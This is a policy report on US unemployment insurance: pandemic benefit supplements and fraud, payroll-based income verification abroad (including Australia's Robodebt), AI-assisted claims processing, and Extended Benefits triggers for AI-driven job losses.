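The $600 supplement exceeded many people's wages. The table applies California's formula, which replaces about half of a worker's pay up to $450 a week.

| Weekly pay before layoff | State benefit | Benefit plus $600 | Share of old pay |
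|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | $200 | $800 | 200% |
| $1,000 | $450 | $1,050 | 105% |
| $3,000 | $450 | $1,050 | 35% |

Ganong, Noel and Vavra estimated replacement rates nationwide in *US Unemployment Insurance Replacement Rates During the Pandemic* (2020) by combining earnings data with each state's rules. Between April and July 2020, 76 percent of workers eligible for regular UI could get more than their lost wages, and the median replacement rate was 145 percent. When the economists also accounted for lost employer benefits, such as health insurance, and for differences in how wages and UI are taxed, 69 percent could still get more than they had lost, and the median was 134 percent. These rates reflect what the rules allowed, not delays in payment such as those in Florida, where people whose claims were stuck in the state's system were receiving nothing.

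The federal programs had a large effect on a low-paid worker's annual income. Suppose a cashier earned $400 a week until late March 2020 and was then out of work for the rest of the year, in a state that replaced half her pay. She earned about $5,200 in wages. If every payment eventually arrived, she also got $13,600 over the 17 weeks with the supplement, $4,400 over the next 22 weeks, and $1,800 from Lost Wages Assistance, which brought her income for the year to $25,000. With regular UI alone, her benefits would have lasted 26 weeks and her income for the year would have been $10,400. The poverty line for two people was $17,240 that year, so the federal programs could lift her and a child from well below the line to well above it. Even without counting her stimulus check, she received $4,200 more than she would have earned by working all year.

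Opponents complained that the supplement kept people from working, and standard economic models predicted that it would reduce employment considerably. The supplement was a good test of this prediction because Congress started it in April 2020, let it end in July and restarted it at half the size in January 2021. If it had been keeping many people from working, they should have found jobs much faster once it stopped.

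Ganong, Greig and colleagues looked for that pattern in records on individual households. In *Spending and Job Search Impacts of Expanded Unemployment Benefits* (2021), they found that the rate at which people found jobs was quite stable. They estimated that the expanded benefits raised total spending by 2.0 to 2.6 percent and lowered employment by 0.2 to 0.4 percent. With about 145 million people at work, that is 290,000 to 580,000 jobs. The estimate leaves out the jobs that the extra spending supported, so the net loss was probably smaller.

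*Spending and Job-Finding Impacts of Expanded Unemployment Benefits*, the final version of the study, reached the same conclusion. It also found that households that normally had little money in the bank kept spending a large share of each extra dollar even when the supplement had left them with savings. Economists had often assumed that such households spend quickly only because they are short of cash. If the habit is more permanent, a supplement still supports local businesses after families have caught up on their bills.

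GAO reviewed 30 studies of expanded UI during the pandemic and the 2007–2009 recession and also concluded that it had a limited effect on returning to work. A limited effect is not zero, and the finding depends on the circumstances. In the summer of 2020, many employers had closed, some workers feared infection, and others were waiting for their old employer to call them back, so these workers were unlikely to take a different job quickly.

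By the spring of 2021 the economy had reopened and the argument against the federal benefits was stronger. Montana announced on May 4 that it would stop paying them, and other Republican-led states followed. In all, 24 states left at least one program before September. Their governors said that employers could not find staff, and a weak jobs report the week of Montana's announcement seemed to support them. *Post-Pandemic Reforms to Unemployment Insurance*, in The Regulatory Review, summarizes an article by Bae, which found that financial hardship and depression rose among gig workers, freelancers and others in nontraditional jobs when 16 states ended the expanded benefits. This is evidence of harm from ending benefits early, but it does not show how many people went back to work as a result. The governors could answer that some hardship was necessary to fill vacancies.

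### Fraud

By May 2020, international crime rings had begun to flood the new programs with false claims. Many used personal data stolen in earlier breaches, such as the 2017 theft from the credit agency Equifax. PUA was the easiest target because, for its first nine months, applicants could state that they had been self-employed without proving any earnings.

States made this worse by moving staff from checking claims to paying them. In the Inspector General's survey, 54 percent of the states that responded had temporarily suspended some of their fraud and accuracy controls to pay people faster. At the start of the pandemic, only a few states compared their claims with those in other states. Investigators linked one claimant to 235 other claims in three states. California paid 87 of them, worth almost $1.6 million.

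The total amount stolen is uncertain. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, put it at $100 billion or more, which is at least 11 percent of the $872.5 billion the Labor Department estimates was spent on pandemic unemployment programs. The Inspector General examined 214 cases in California, Georgia, Kentucky and Michigan and estimated that likely fraudsters took 13.8 percent of the money in the first six months. The four states were not chosen at random, so that rate can't be applied to the whole country. The sample is more useful for comparing programs. Of the 98 PUA claims, 22 were probably fraudulent, compared with 3 of the 116 regular UI claims. Employers' wage reports make regular UI rigid for new workers, but they also make it much harder to defraud.

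The audit found that the four states paid 42.4 percent of the money improperly. Most of these payments were not fraud, though people often read the figure that way. Auditors count a payment as improper if the paperwork is missing, even when the person was entitled to the money. Michigan's rate was 68 percent largely because its PUA form left out a required question about whether the claimant was able and available to work.

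Fraud also slowed payments to honest people. Some states temporarily stopped all benefits while they worked out how to block false claims, and many then added identity checks for everyone. One Massachusetts claimant told GAO she went without money from November to February while she repeatedly sent in proof. Fraud left some people with tax bills too. By January 2021, tens of thousands had received tax forms for unemployment benefits that someone else had collected in their name.

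### Debts that honest claimants did not owe

In October 2020, states began telling PUA recipients that they had been overpaid and had to return the money. Evermore describes two ways this happened to people who had done nothing wrong.

Several states had asked applicants only once, when they applied, how COVID-19 had cost them their work. In the fall, the Labor Department told states that they needed a reason for each week claimed. These states then had to go back and ask everyone who had claimed since the spring. They classified anyone who did not reply as overpaid, including people who never received the question.

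Other states had raised their minimum PUA payment every three months, because the older disaster program that Congress modeled PUA on worked that way. The department wanted them to keep the original minimum throughout. As a result, people who had received the amount their state told them to expect now owed part of it back.

At first states could not cancel these debts. The December 2020 law let them do so if the claimant was not at fault and repayment would be unfair. In May 2021 the Labor Department allowed states to forgive whole groups at once, but only in two narrow situations. Agencies that were still behind on first payments had to review all other cases one at a time.

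The weekly question achieved little in the Inspector General's sample. Of the 98 PUA claimants, 28 had not confirmed their COVID-19 reason as the rules required, while only 3 had no valid reason. A state that enforced the rule strictly would have pursued about nine people over paperwork for each one who lacked a valid reason.

In 2024 states were still sorting out overpayments to ordinary claimants, in some cases because they had paid PUA to people who should have received regular UI. In June 2026 the House passed a bill that would give prosecutors ten years instead of five to bring pandemic unemployment fraud cases.

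### What carries over to AI

Congress moved quickly in March 2020 because the job losses were obvious. Employers blamed AI for about 142,000 job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, fewer than the number of people who filed for UI on an average day in late March 2020. If AI displaced a million people a year, it would add about 19,000 claims a week to the current 194,000, so no single week would look like an emergency. Congress fought over renewing the supplement even when unemployment was far higher than it is now, which suggests it might argue for a long time over slower, less obvious job losses.

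Slower job losses would strain the agencies less. Doubling their present workload would take about ten million extra claims a year and, based on the relationship Lachowska and colleagues found, would cut the share of first payments made on time by about 7 percentage points. That decline would be bad, but much smaller than the one in 2020. The danger is greater in a single state where several large employers cut office jobs in the same quarter, and greater still if Congress asks states to launch a new program at the same time.

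The studies of job finding are harder to apply to job loss from AI. Many people who returned to work in 2020 went back to the employer that had laid them off, and the Ganong study found that these recalls were important throughout the pandemic. About a third of the jobs lost at the start came back within two months, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. A claims clerk replaced by software has no recall to wait for, and generous benefits could delay her move into a different occupation. The pandemic research can't show how long that delay would be.

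The $600 supplement also suited the workers the pandemic hit hardest, many of whom had low-paid service jobs. It would do much less for the people AI seems most likely to displace first. The $3,000-a-week developer in California would still have lost nearly two-thirds of her pay. Raising the state's maximum benefit would help someone on her salary more than a flat supplement with the same average cost.

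Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA) required claimants to have a COVID-19 reason for their lost work. For an agency, this was about as easy as a test of cause could be, since the whole country knew why restaurants and theaters had closed. It still produced false debts and a great deal of paperwork. A freelance translator asked each week whether AI is the reason she has no commissions would find it much harder to answer honestly, and an agency would find her answer even harder to check.

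Evermore, who worked on UI policy throughout the crisis, argues that Congress should repair regular UI now instead of adding another emergency program to it later. The record supports her on coverage. PUA reached people no other program reached, but because states had to invent it in a month, it started slowly, paid many of them the wrong amount and attracted most of the fraud. Her argument is weaker for the weekly supplement, which was simple to calculate. States had paid one before, and the average state started within 25 days. If Congress waits until the next emergency, it can probably still top up the benefits of people already in the system, but finding and paying everyone else requires a system built in advance.

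## Checking income and identity with payroll data

To pay people soon after a layoff, an agency has to know what they were earning, whether their pay has stopped, and whether they are who they say they are. Employers have the wage figures in their payroll software by payday, but how soon an agency can use them depends mainly on how often employers must report them to the government. Employers report every payday in the United Kingdom and once a quarter in most American states.

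### How old the records are

American employers generally have a month after each quarter ends to report what they paid each worker. States have up to four months after the quarter ends to send those figures to the National Directory of New Hires, a federal database of wages and employment, according to the Office of Child Support Enforcement's *A Guide to the National Directory of New Hires* (2020). A paycheck from January 4, 2027, could therefore reach the database as late as July 31.

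Quarterly totals also don't show which month the pay stopped. Suppose a parent with one child earns $1,500 a week and loses her job six weeks into the quarter. Her quarterly record shows $9,000, an average of $3,000 a month. That is above the Medicaid limit of about $2,490 for two people, even though she earned nothing in the last month. Medicaid agencies can use quarterly wages to verify income but SNAP agencies can't, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *How to Streamline Verification of Eligibility for Medicaid and SNAP*.

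The directory also has a faster file that lists people starting new jobs. Employers must report a new hire within 20 days, and state and federal offices then have a combined ten working days to process the report, so a hire can take about five weeks to appear. The report includes the worker's name and Social Security number, the employer and the start date, but not the wage. States can use the file to catch people who keep claiming unemployment benefits after finding work, but they can't use it to confirm a layoff because employers don't report departures.

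Agencies that need newer figures often buy them. The best-known seller is the credit agency Equifax, whose database, The Work Number, holds payroll records that employers supply. *Modern Income Verification* (Garden-Monheit, Meuse and colleagues, 2026) puts the price at $15 or more for some checks and cites an estimate that federal and state agencies together spend nearly $1 billion a year. Despite the price, the databases are often incomplete.

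| System | What employers report | How old it can be |
|---|---|---|
| US quarterly wage records | Total pay for the quarter | Up to about seven months in the national file |
| US new-hire directory | Name, employer and start date | Up to about five weeks |
| US commercial databases | Pay for each period, from employers that take part | Often only since the last payroll |
| UK Real Time Information | Pay, tax and a range of hours, every payday | Usually a day or less |
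| Australia's Single Touch Payroll | Pay and tax, every payday | Usually a few days |

The UK introduced its payday reporting system in April 2013. Australia began requiring payday reports from larger employers in 2018 and from smaller ones a year later. Its welfare agency now uses them to fill in much of the earnings report that people on benefits check and submit each fortnight.

### From payday to payment in Britain

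British employers must report each employee's pay to the tax authority on or before payday. The tax authority sends new reports to the Department for Work and Pensions four times a day, according to Revenuebenefits' *Universal credit*, a guide for benefits advisers. The department matches the reports to people on Universal Credit and adds up the pay reported for each of them during their monthly assessment period. It pays the award about a week after the period ends, so new claimants wait five weeks for their first payment.

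For people already on Universal Credit, the feed makes the benefit rise after a layoff without a new claim, a form, a letter from the employer or a decision by a caseworker. Suppose a part-time clerk's assessment period runs from the 20th to the 19th, and she gets her last wages on September 28, 2026. Her October payment still reflects those wages. The next period, from October 20 to November 19, contains none, so she gets the full award around November 26. That is 59 days after her last payday, which is slow for someone with no savings.

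A payroll report that arrives on the wrong day can distort a claimant's recorded income, because the department counts pay in the period in which it receives the data and assumes zero earnings if nothing arrives. If an employer files at 10 p.m. on the last day of the period, after the final data transfer, the claimant appears to have had no wages that month and may appear to have had two paychecks the next. In a 2016 case, an employer reported January's wages a day late, on February 1, and the department counted them with February's. The department at first defended its decision and conceded only when the case reached a higher tribunal.

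In the most important lawsuit, the employers had done nothing wrong. CPAG's *Universal credit, earned income and monthly pay* describes four single mothers whose monthly paydays fell close to the end of their assessment periods. One mother's period ran from the 30th to the 29th. Her employer paid her on the last working day of each month, which was Thursday, November 30, 2017, and then Friday, December 29, so both payments fell in the same period.

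This cost the mothers money as well as making their income uneven. Parents can earn a set amount, the work allowance, before their Universal Credit starts to fall, but a parent with two paydays in one period gets only one allowance for both. The table uses the 2020 rules, under which a parent with housing support had an allowance of £292 a month and lost 63 pence of benefit for each further pound of pay. The mother in the table takes home £1,000 a month and would get £1,200 in Universal Credit if she earned nothing.

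| Paydays | First month's award | Second month's award | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in each month | £754 | £754 | £1,508 |
| Two, then none | £124 | £1,200 | £1,324 |

She loses £184, and in the first month she has £630 less benefit than usual. The same clash can help people with higher pay. A mother who takes home £1,900 would gain about £826, because two paychecks in one month can't push her award below zero and she gets the full £1,200 in the month with no paycheck.

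Between them, the four women fell behind on rent, ran up overdraft fees and used food banks. One turned down a promotion, and another left her job to look for one with a different payday. The department argued that it couldn't easily change its computer program. In June 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the department's refusal to find a solution was irrational, which English courts rarely find against a minister. New rules in November 2020 let officials move one of the two payments to another month, and the correction became automatic in August 2021, more than three and a half years after the December payday.

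The fix covers only people paid monthly. Hall reports in *UC, wages and monthly assessment periods now* that a tribunal has since ruled that the treatment of people paid every four weeks is lawful, and that another challenge to the monthly system failed. People whose employer reported their pay late can ask for a correction, but usually have to spot the mistake themselves.

The payroll feed doesn't cover self-employment. Freelancers report their own income each month, and after their first year in business the department usually assumes they earn at least what the minimum wage would pay for the hours it expects them to work. A translator whose commissions have stopped can get a smaller benefit because of income she doesn't have, unless the department accepts that she is no longer really in business.

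### Robodebt: a year's pay spread over 26 fortnights

Australia's Robodebt scheme used tax records to look for people who had under-reported their earnings while on benefits. Entitlement depended on earnings in each fortnight, but the tax records covered a whole year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the program divided the year's pay by 26 and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the person had to show that their report was right. Anyone who couldn't, or who didn't reply, got a bill.

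Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year, then lost her job and spent the other 13 fortnights on benefits, correctly reporting no earnings. Her tax record would show A$26,000, which the program would average to A$1,000 for every fortnight of the year. Suppose also that her benefit was A$500 a fortnight and fell by 50 cents for each dollar she earned above A$100 (the real formula was more complicated). With A$1,000 of earnings she would have been due only A$50, so the program would bill her A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in total, although she owed nothing.

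Deanna Amato, whose 2019 test case led the government to admit that the scheme was unlawful, had almost exactly this history. She worked full time for six months and then claimed a student benefit. Uneven income like hers was common. An analysis of official records for the royal commission into Robodebt, published by Austaxpolicy, found that only about 5 percent of people with earnings on the main unemployment benefit had a stable income through the year. Among young people on benefits, fewer than 3 percent did.

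The program began as a pilot in 2015 and checked income as far back as the 2010–11 tax year, so people could be asked to prove what they had earned five years before. It had drawn heavy criticism by the end of 2016, and the government paused it in January 2017. The government resumed it later that year, after the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, concluded that the program was lawful. In November 2019, after its chief legal adviser had concluded that parts of the method were unlawful, the government stopped raising debts based solely on averaged income. It later repaid the money it had collected that way.

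Officials had received legal advice in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law. In March 2026 the Anti-Corruption Commission found that one senior official had misled colleagues preparing the proposal for Cabinet and another had misled the Ombudsman. It cleared four other people.

Payday data would have shown that Amato's wages stopped before her benefits began. An agency can make the same mistake whenever it uses income from a long period to judge a shorter one, and American quarterly records make that easy to do. Robodebt also left recipients to find old payslips and treated a failure to reply as proof of debt, whereas a caseworker who noticed the mismatch could have phoned the employer.

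### Canada paid first

Canada's Emergency Response Benefit paid C$500 a week between March 15 and October 3, 2020. Applicants declared that they had earned at least C$5,000 in 2019 or in the previous 12 months and had lost work because of the pandemic, and the government mostly accepted these declarations without checking them. Payments usually arrived within four days of an application, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Specific COVID-19 Benefits* (2022). American states took an average of 38 days after the pandemic aid law passed to pay their first freelancer. Canada's poverty rate was 6.4 percent in 2020, and Statistics Canada estimated that it would have been 11.6 percent without the pandemic programs.

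By 2022 the auditors had found C$4.6 billion in overpayments to individuals, about 4 percent of the C$110 billion that Canada paid to people through these programs. About two-thirds, C$3.1 billion, resulted from the government's decision to pay some people C$2,000 in advance to get money out quickly. It planned to deduct the advance from later benefits, but 1.8 million people stopped claiming before it had recovered the full amount. The other C$1.5 billion went to people who received more than one benefit for the same weeks.

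Another C$12 billion or so went to people whose tax records raised doubts, mostly because they seemed to have earned less than C$5,000. If all of those payments were wrong, the error rate would be about 15 percent. The auditors' headline figure of C$27.4 billion in doubtful payments also includes a wage subsidy for employers. The auditors blamed the errors partly on the lack of up-to-date payroll data of the kind the UK and Ireland had used to manage their pandemic benefits.

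The plan was to check eligibility after paying, but the checks came late and covered few people. The tax agency planned to examine about 12 percent of recipients and the employment department about 4 percent. The first notices, about the C$2,000 advances, went out in November 2021, and the tax agency began sending its own in May 2022 (Government of Canada (2022)). Many people therefore learned of a debt two years after spending the money.

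Some people had never really gained from the federal benefit. *Let it be over*, from the anti-poverty foundation Maytree, describes people on provincial welfare whose caseworkers told them to apply for it. The province cut their welfare payments because of the new income, and the tax agency later demanded the federal money back. Maytree counts nearly 774,000 people who still owed the agency a total of C$10.35 billion, or about C$13,400 each on average.

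The agency gave the same total, more than C$10 billion, for November 2025 (BNN Bloomberg, *Tax agency says more than $10 billion in pandemic benefits must be repaid*, 2025). By September 2026 the debt had fallen to C$5.56 billion (Cummings, *CRA still owed over $5B in COVID-19 benefits sent to ineligible recipients*, 2026). Most of the drop probably came from the government writing off C$4.5 billion of pandemic benefits in the last fiscal year, up from C$26 million the year before (Lord, *Ottawa wrote off $4.5B in COVID benefit repayments last year*, 2026).

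### Wrong payments against late ones

Suppose 100,000 people claim $500 a week at the same time, 90,000 of them are entitled to it, and the agency needs six weeks to check everyone. If it checks first, 90,000 people wait up to six weeks for $3,000 each, or $270 million in total. If it pays first, 10,000 people get $30 million they shouldn't have, and the agency can recover some of it. On those numbers, paying first is better.

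Paying first loses more money if it attracts more false claims. Someone who misreads a rule makes one wrong claim, but a crime ring with a list of stolen Social Security numbers can make thousands. If it files 200,000, paying first loses another $600 million, and there is nobody to bill for it. The United States had this problem in 2020, when thieves took perhaps $100 billion or more. In Canada, officials had found about 36,000 cases of identity theft in benefits for individuals by mid-2022, worth C$139 million. That was little more than 0.1 percent of the money paid, though they may have missed many cases.

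Agencies should therefore check identity before they pay, even if they check income later. The Regulatory Review notes that the Bipartisan Policy Center recommends better digital identity checks and more data sharing between states, while making sure honest applicants can still get through. Checks can hold up honest applicants, as they did the Massachusetts claimant who spent a winter sending in proof. Someone who fails an online check needs a quick way to prove who they are in person.

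Payday data would also help detect identity theft. A thief who claims benefits in the name of someone still at work can pass a test based on quarterly wages, because the real worker has earned enough to qualify. With payday data, the agency would see the worker's next paycheck arrive.

Income and eligibility are better suited to provisional payment, in which the agency pays on the evidence it has and corrects the amount later. Some American programs already work this way. Medicaid agencies may enroll people before verifying their income. SNAP must help applicants with almost no money within seven days, and can postpone most verification other than identity. An agency can safely make provisional payments to a laid-off clerk with two years of steady wages, since the main thing left to check is why the job ended.

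Provisional payments work only if people can repay money they received through an honest mistake without being ruined. The UK generally limits deductions from Universal Credit to 15 percent of the basic allowance, or a little over £60 a month for a single adult. Canada charged no interest on overpayments of its emergency benefit, and since July 2024 has threatened legal action only against people who can afford to repay but won't cooperate (Canada Revenue Agency's *COVID-19 benefits* (2024)). But the agency normally had three years to check a payment and then six years to collect the debt. A much shorter deadline, except in cases of fraud, would spare people years of worry and push the agency to check while employers still remember the facts.

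If people expect the government to forgive debts from wrong payments, more of them will make doubtful claims, and those who repaid promptly will feel cheated. Recipients in Canada had repaid more than C$3.3 billion to the tax agency by mid-2024. Forgiveness is easiest to defend where the government caused the overpayment, as it did with the C$2,000 advances.

### American pilots in 2025 and 2026

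The work requirements in the 2025 budget law made old wage data a more pressing problem in the United States, because quarterly records may be too old to show whether someone has met them. One alternative is for applicants to log in to their payroll provider or gig platform and let the agency read their pay directly.

Early results are encouraging but limited. Most participants who connected finished in under 15 minutes, and caseworkers found the reports easier to review than uploaded payslips, according to the Route Fifty commentary *States have more than one option for 2027 benefits verification* (2026). That figure excludes people who couldn't connect. Some will have forgotten their password, and a worker whose employer has just cut off her account may be unable to log in.

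The federal government has its own tool, the Emmy App, which several states have tested. CMS's *Eligibility made easy* says that a few states are still piloting its income check and one is piloting its work requirements check. As of September 2026, the agency couldn't take on new pilots, though more may follow in 2027. States can run the app themselves for free, apart from the cost of hosting and a payroll data provider. The Department of Agriculture is also sharing $38 million among the 53 agencies that run SNAP to help them verify earnings electronically (FNA's *FY 2026 SNAP EVS NOFA*). California alone spends more than twice that amount each year on commercial wage data.

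Garden-Monheit and colleagues propose that states require employers to report wages and hours every pay period, instead of reporting wages every quarter. Employers already enter these figures in their payroll software, and many of the companies that supply it in the United States already send payday reports in the UK. Illinois requires monthly reports but exempts employers with fewer than 25 workers. Garden-Monheit and colleagues project a 25 to 40 percent cut in unemployment overpayments to people who have gone back to work, because states would learn of the new jobs sooner. They give no comparable estimate of the cost to employers. They also advise against judging eligibility on a single pay period, since many workers' hours vary. Following this advice would avoid some of the problems Britain has had with paydays.

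For sudden job loss, the larger benefit of having employers report wages every payday would be to new workers. For example, a graduate's standard base period might leave out five of her eight months of wages. With payday reports, the state would have all eight months on file when she applied, but it would still need a law allowing it to count them.

### AI in claims processing

States are also trying AI on the slow part of a claim, the disputes that staff settle by hand. In June 2025, at a panel organized by The Century Foundation, the head of New Hampshire's unemployment program described eight planned uses, including giving claimants information and assembling records for appeals. The state was then testing one tool that collects more accurate details at the start of a claim so that staff can decide it sooner. Amy Perez of Stanford University's RegLab described how a good assistant of this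 kind might set out the events in order, flag conflicting statements, cite the relevant law, link to the documents and leave the decision to a person.

New Hampshire stops its models from learning once they are in use, so that the same facts keep producing the same answers. The panel reported no figures on speed or accuracy, so it is still unclear whether these tools shorten the wait for a first payment.

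Michigan's experience shows the risk of letting software decide who has committed fraud. About a decade ago, the state's MiDAS system automatically accused thousands of people of fraud, and they lost their benefits. One of its methods was to spread a worker's quarterly pay evenly across the weeks of the quarter, much as Robodebt did with annual income. A person who worked in January and claimed benefits in March could therefore appear to have lied about their earnings. When the state reviewed the accusations made without human involvement, it found that more than nine in ten were wrong.

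A tool that helps staff in quiet years is likely to be used less carefully in a crisis. States moved staff from checking claims to paying them in 2020, and Perez urged them not to do the same with the people who monitor AI. If a tool gives bad advice on 2 percent of claims, it would make 20 mistakes a week in a state handling 1,000 claims a week, and 1,000 mistakes a week if claims rose to 50,000. If the reviewers are answering phones, claimants will notice those mistakes before the state does.

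## Triggers that extend benefits automatically

Better records can get a laid-off clerk her first payment sooner, but they don't increase the number of weeks she can collect. Regular unemployment insurance (UI) stops after 26 weeks in most states. After that, further benefits depend on a new act of Congress or a trigger already in the law. The permanent program with such a trigger, Extended Benefits (EB), has not paid benefits for any week of unemployment since April 9, 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service.

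### How Extended Benefits works now

EB uses two measures of unemployment. The total unemployment rate, the one in the news, is the share of the labor force that is out of work and looking for a job. It comes from the monthly household survey. The insured unemployment rate is the number of people claiming regular UI divided by the number of jobs that UI covers. It comes from state claims records, which the Labor Department publishes about twelve days after the week they cover.

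Every state has to apply the 5 percent test in the table. States can also choose to adopt the 6 percent test, the total-rate tests, or both.

| Test | Rate over the latest 13 weeks or three months | Comparison with earlier years | Extra weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insured rate (required) | At least 5% | At least 120% of the average for the same weeks of the two previous years | Up to 13 |
| Insured rate (optional) | At least 6% | None | Up to 13 |
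| Total rate (optional) | At least 6.5% | At least 110% of the same period in either of the two previous years | Up to 13 |
| Total rate, higher level | At least 8% | Same as for 6.5% | Up to 20 |

Claimants can't combine weeks from different tests, so 20 is the most anyone can get. Many would get fewer, because the law sets a claimant's extra weeks at the smallest of several amounts, one of which is half of her regular entitlement. A Floridian with 12 weeks of regular benefits would get only six extra weeks at the 13-week level.

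Claimants also face stricter rules than they did on regular UI. They need the equivalent of 20 weeks of full-time work in their base period, which excludes a Californian who qualified on a single quarter's wages. They must accept "any work within such individual's capabilities", so an accountant who turns down a warehouse job could lose her payments.

States pay half the cost of extended benefits from their own unemployment taxes. If 20,000 people each collected 13 weeks at the national average benefit of $475, benefits would total about $124 million and the state would owe $62 million, while ordinary claims were already draining its fund. That gives states a reason to avoid the optional tests. When the federal government temporarily paid the full cost during the pandemic, 13 states adopted the total-rate test but wrote their laws so that it would expire when full federal funding ended.

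### Why the insured rate stays low

In the week ending July 11, 2026, about 1.85 million people were claiming regular benefits, which the U.S. Department of Labor puts at 1.2 percent of covered jobs. For the national rate to reach 5 percent, about 7.7 million people would have to claim, more than the 7.1 million who were officially unemployed in October.

The insured rate is so low because most unemployed people don't receive UI. Under 30 percent received it in 2023, and under 13 percent did in Kentucky, Florida, North Carolina and Virginia, according to NELP's *The Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act Will Help Workers*, which uses Labor Department records. The national figure is about twice the share implied by the 2022 household survey.

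Suppose a state's covered jobs equal 90 percent of its labor force. If half of its unemployed people collect benefits, the insured rate reaches 5 percent when total unemployment is 9 percent. If 30 percent collect, unemployment has to reach 15 percent, and if 13 percent collect, about 35 percent. The real thresholds would be somewhat lower, because layoffs raise the share of unemployed people who qualify. But when a state makes UI hard to get, its workers are also unlikely to ever get extra weeks through the required test.

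Claims respond to unemployment differently across states. NELP's *UI benefits have not kept up with the rise in unemployment* (2026) found that claims rose more than 10 percent in Oregon, Massachusetts and Washington, DC, as their job markets weakened in 2025.

People who run out of regular benefits are also no longer counted in the insured unemployment rate. In 2023, when Florida and North Carolina capped regular benefits at 12 weeks, 55 percent of recipients in those states used up their benefits before finding work. The insured rate in such a state can therefore fall while the same people remain jobless.

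### Why the weeks stop in a long slump

The comparison with earlier years is meant to distinguish a new downturn from unemployment that is always high. But when a slump lasts, those earlier years come to include the slump itself. The table shows a hypothetical state where total unemployment rises from 4 to 9 percent and stays there, while the insured rate rises from 2 to 5.5 percent.

| Year of the slump | Total rate against the lower of the two previous years | Total-rate test | Insured rate against the two-year average | Insured-rate test |
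|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 225% | On | 275% | On |
| Second | 225% | On | 147% | On |
| Third | 100% | Off | 100% | Off |

In the third year both tests switch off, although nobody's job prospects have improved. The optional 6 percent test, which has no look-back, wouldn't help this state either. All extended payments then stop at once, so a claimant who has received four of her 20 extra weeks loses the other 16. The state can't start a new extension for at least 13 weeks.

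This is a serious flaw for job loss from AI. If software permanently reduces demand for clerks, unemployment could rise and stay at a higher level, and after two years the program would treat that level as normal.

### The 2025 bill and the 2026 draft

U.S. Senate's *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act* (2025), the Wyden and Bennet bill, would remove the look-back and have the federal government pay the full cost. A state would enter an extension when any of these was true:

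- Its own total unemployment rate, averaged over three months, was at least 5.5 percent.
- The national rate, averaged the same way, was at least 5.5 percent.
- The national three-month average was at least 0.5 percentage points above its lowest level in the preceding 12 months.
- The state's insured rate was at least 5 percent, with no comparison to earlier years and with people on extended benefits included in the count.

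The 0.5-point test is a version of the Sahm rule, which the economist Claudia Sahm proposed as a way to start payments to households early in a recession. It is based on the change in unemployment rather than the level, so it can trigger an extension while the rate is still low. Under the bill, the extension would end only after the national average had fallen for two months in a row and was both below 5.5 percent and less than 1.5 points above its level when the extension began. The extension would therefore continue if the rate rose and then stayed flat.

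The number of weeks rises with the state or national rate.

| Three-month unemployment rate | Current law, in states that adopted the total-rate tests | 2025 bill |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | None | 13 weeks |
| 6.5% | 13 weeks | 26 weeks |
| 7.5% | 13 weeks | 39 weeks |
| 8.5% | 20 weeks | 52 weeks |

The current-law column assumes the state also passes the look-back test. The bill's weeks come on top of regular benefits, which it would set at a minimum of 26 weeks. The *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025 Section-by-Section Summary*, from Senator Bennet's office, gives 52 extra weeks as the maximum, which would bring the total to 78 with 26 weeks of regular benefits. The total could be longer, because the bill's text doubles the basic 13 weeks when the 0.5-point test and a 5.5 percent test are both met, and adds that increase to the higher tiers. The summary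 doesn't mention this doubling.

Other changes would keep benefits from stopping suddenly. People already collecting extended benefits could continue for up to six months after their state's extension ended, and states could start a new extension without a 13-week gap. Claimants would be entitled to the largest of the possible amounts instead of the smallest. The jobseeker allowance for people outside UI could also last longer when unemployment was high. But self-employed people would get a supplement, raising the allowance to about three-quarters of their old income, only after unemployment passed 7.5 percent.

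A drawback of the national tests is that they would apply in every state. If the national unemployment rate reached 5.5 percent, a state with a 2.5 percent rate would also offer 13 more weeks of benefits, although people there could find work fairly easily.

The October 2026 draft keeps most of this. The U.S. Senate text has the same ten headings on Extended Benefits, including full federal funding, new triggers and extra weeks. Blake reports the same top tier, 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5 percent. The main changes, such as Transition Wages, don't alter the triggers, which still come from a bill designed for recessions.

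### 1.5 million layoffs and no extra weeks

Suppose AI eliminates 1.5 million jobs in a few office occupations, such as bookkeeping, claims processing and customer service. That is more than ten times the job cuts employers blamed on AI in the first eleven months of 2026. Suppose also that 40 percent of the people laid off, or 600,000, are still jobless six months later, when regular benefits end in most states.

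In a labor force of about 170 million, 600,000 more unemployed people would raise a 4 percent unemployment rate by 0.35 percentage points, to 4.35 percent. That would not switch on the triggers in the 2025 bill, which require a rate of 5.5 percent or a rise of 0.5 points, or those in current law, which require at least 6.5 percent. If all 600,000 were claiming UI, the insured unemployment rate would rise from 1.2 to about 1.6 percent, still below the 5 percent threshold.

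The people affected would still be in something like a deep recession. If their occupations had six million workers in total, 600,000 jobless people would add ten points to the unemployment rate in those occupations. The national rate would rise much less because it also counts nurses, electricians and others whose work AI hasn't affected.

This result depends on how quickly the layoffs happen. Everyone laid off is jobless at first, so the national rate rises by more than 0.35 points if the cuts come close together. The next table assumes that about 14 percent of those still jobless find work each month, which leaves 40 percent of the laid-off workers jobless after six months.

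| How the 1.5 million layoffs arrive | Largest rise in the three-month average | 0.5-point test |
|---|---|---|
| All in one month | 0.76 points | On |
| Evenly over six months | 0.57 points | On |
| Evenly over a year | At most 0.42 points | Off |
| Evenly over two years | At most 0.25 points | Off |

The 2025 bill's 0.5-point test would therefore detect a very sudden wave of job losses, but it might not help the people who lost their jobs. If all 1.5 million office workers were laid off on January 4, 2027, the test would switch on in early March, when the Bureau of Labor Statistics published February's figures. The average would peak in March and then fall as people found work. By early June it would have fallen twice, and the test would switch off. The workers' 26 weeks of regular benefits would end in early July. The six-month grace period wouldn't cover them, because they wouldn't have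 started collecting extended benefits. Only those in a state with unemployment above 5.5 percent would get more weeks.

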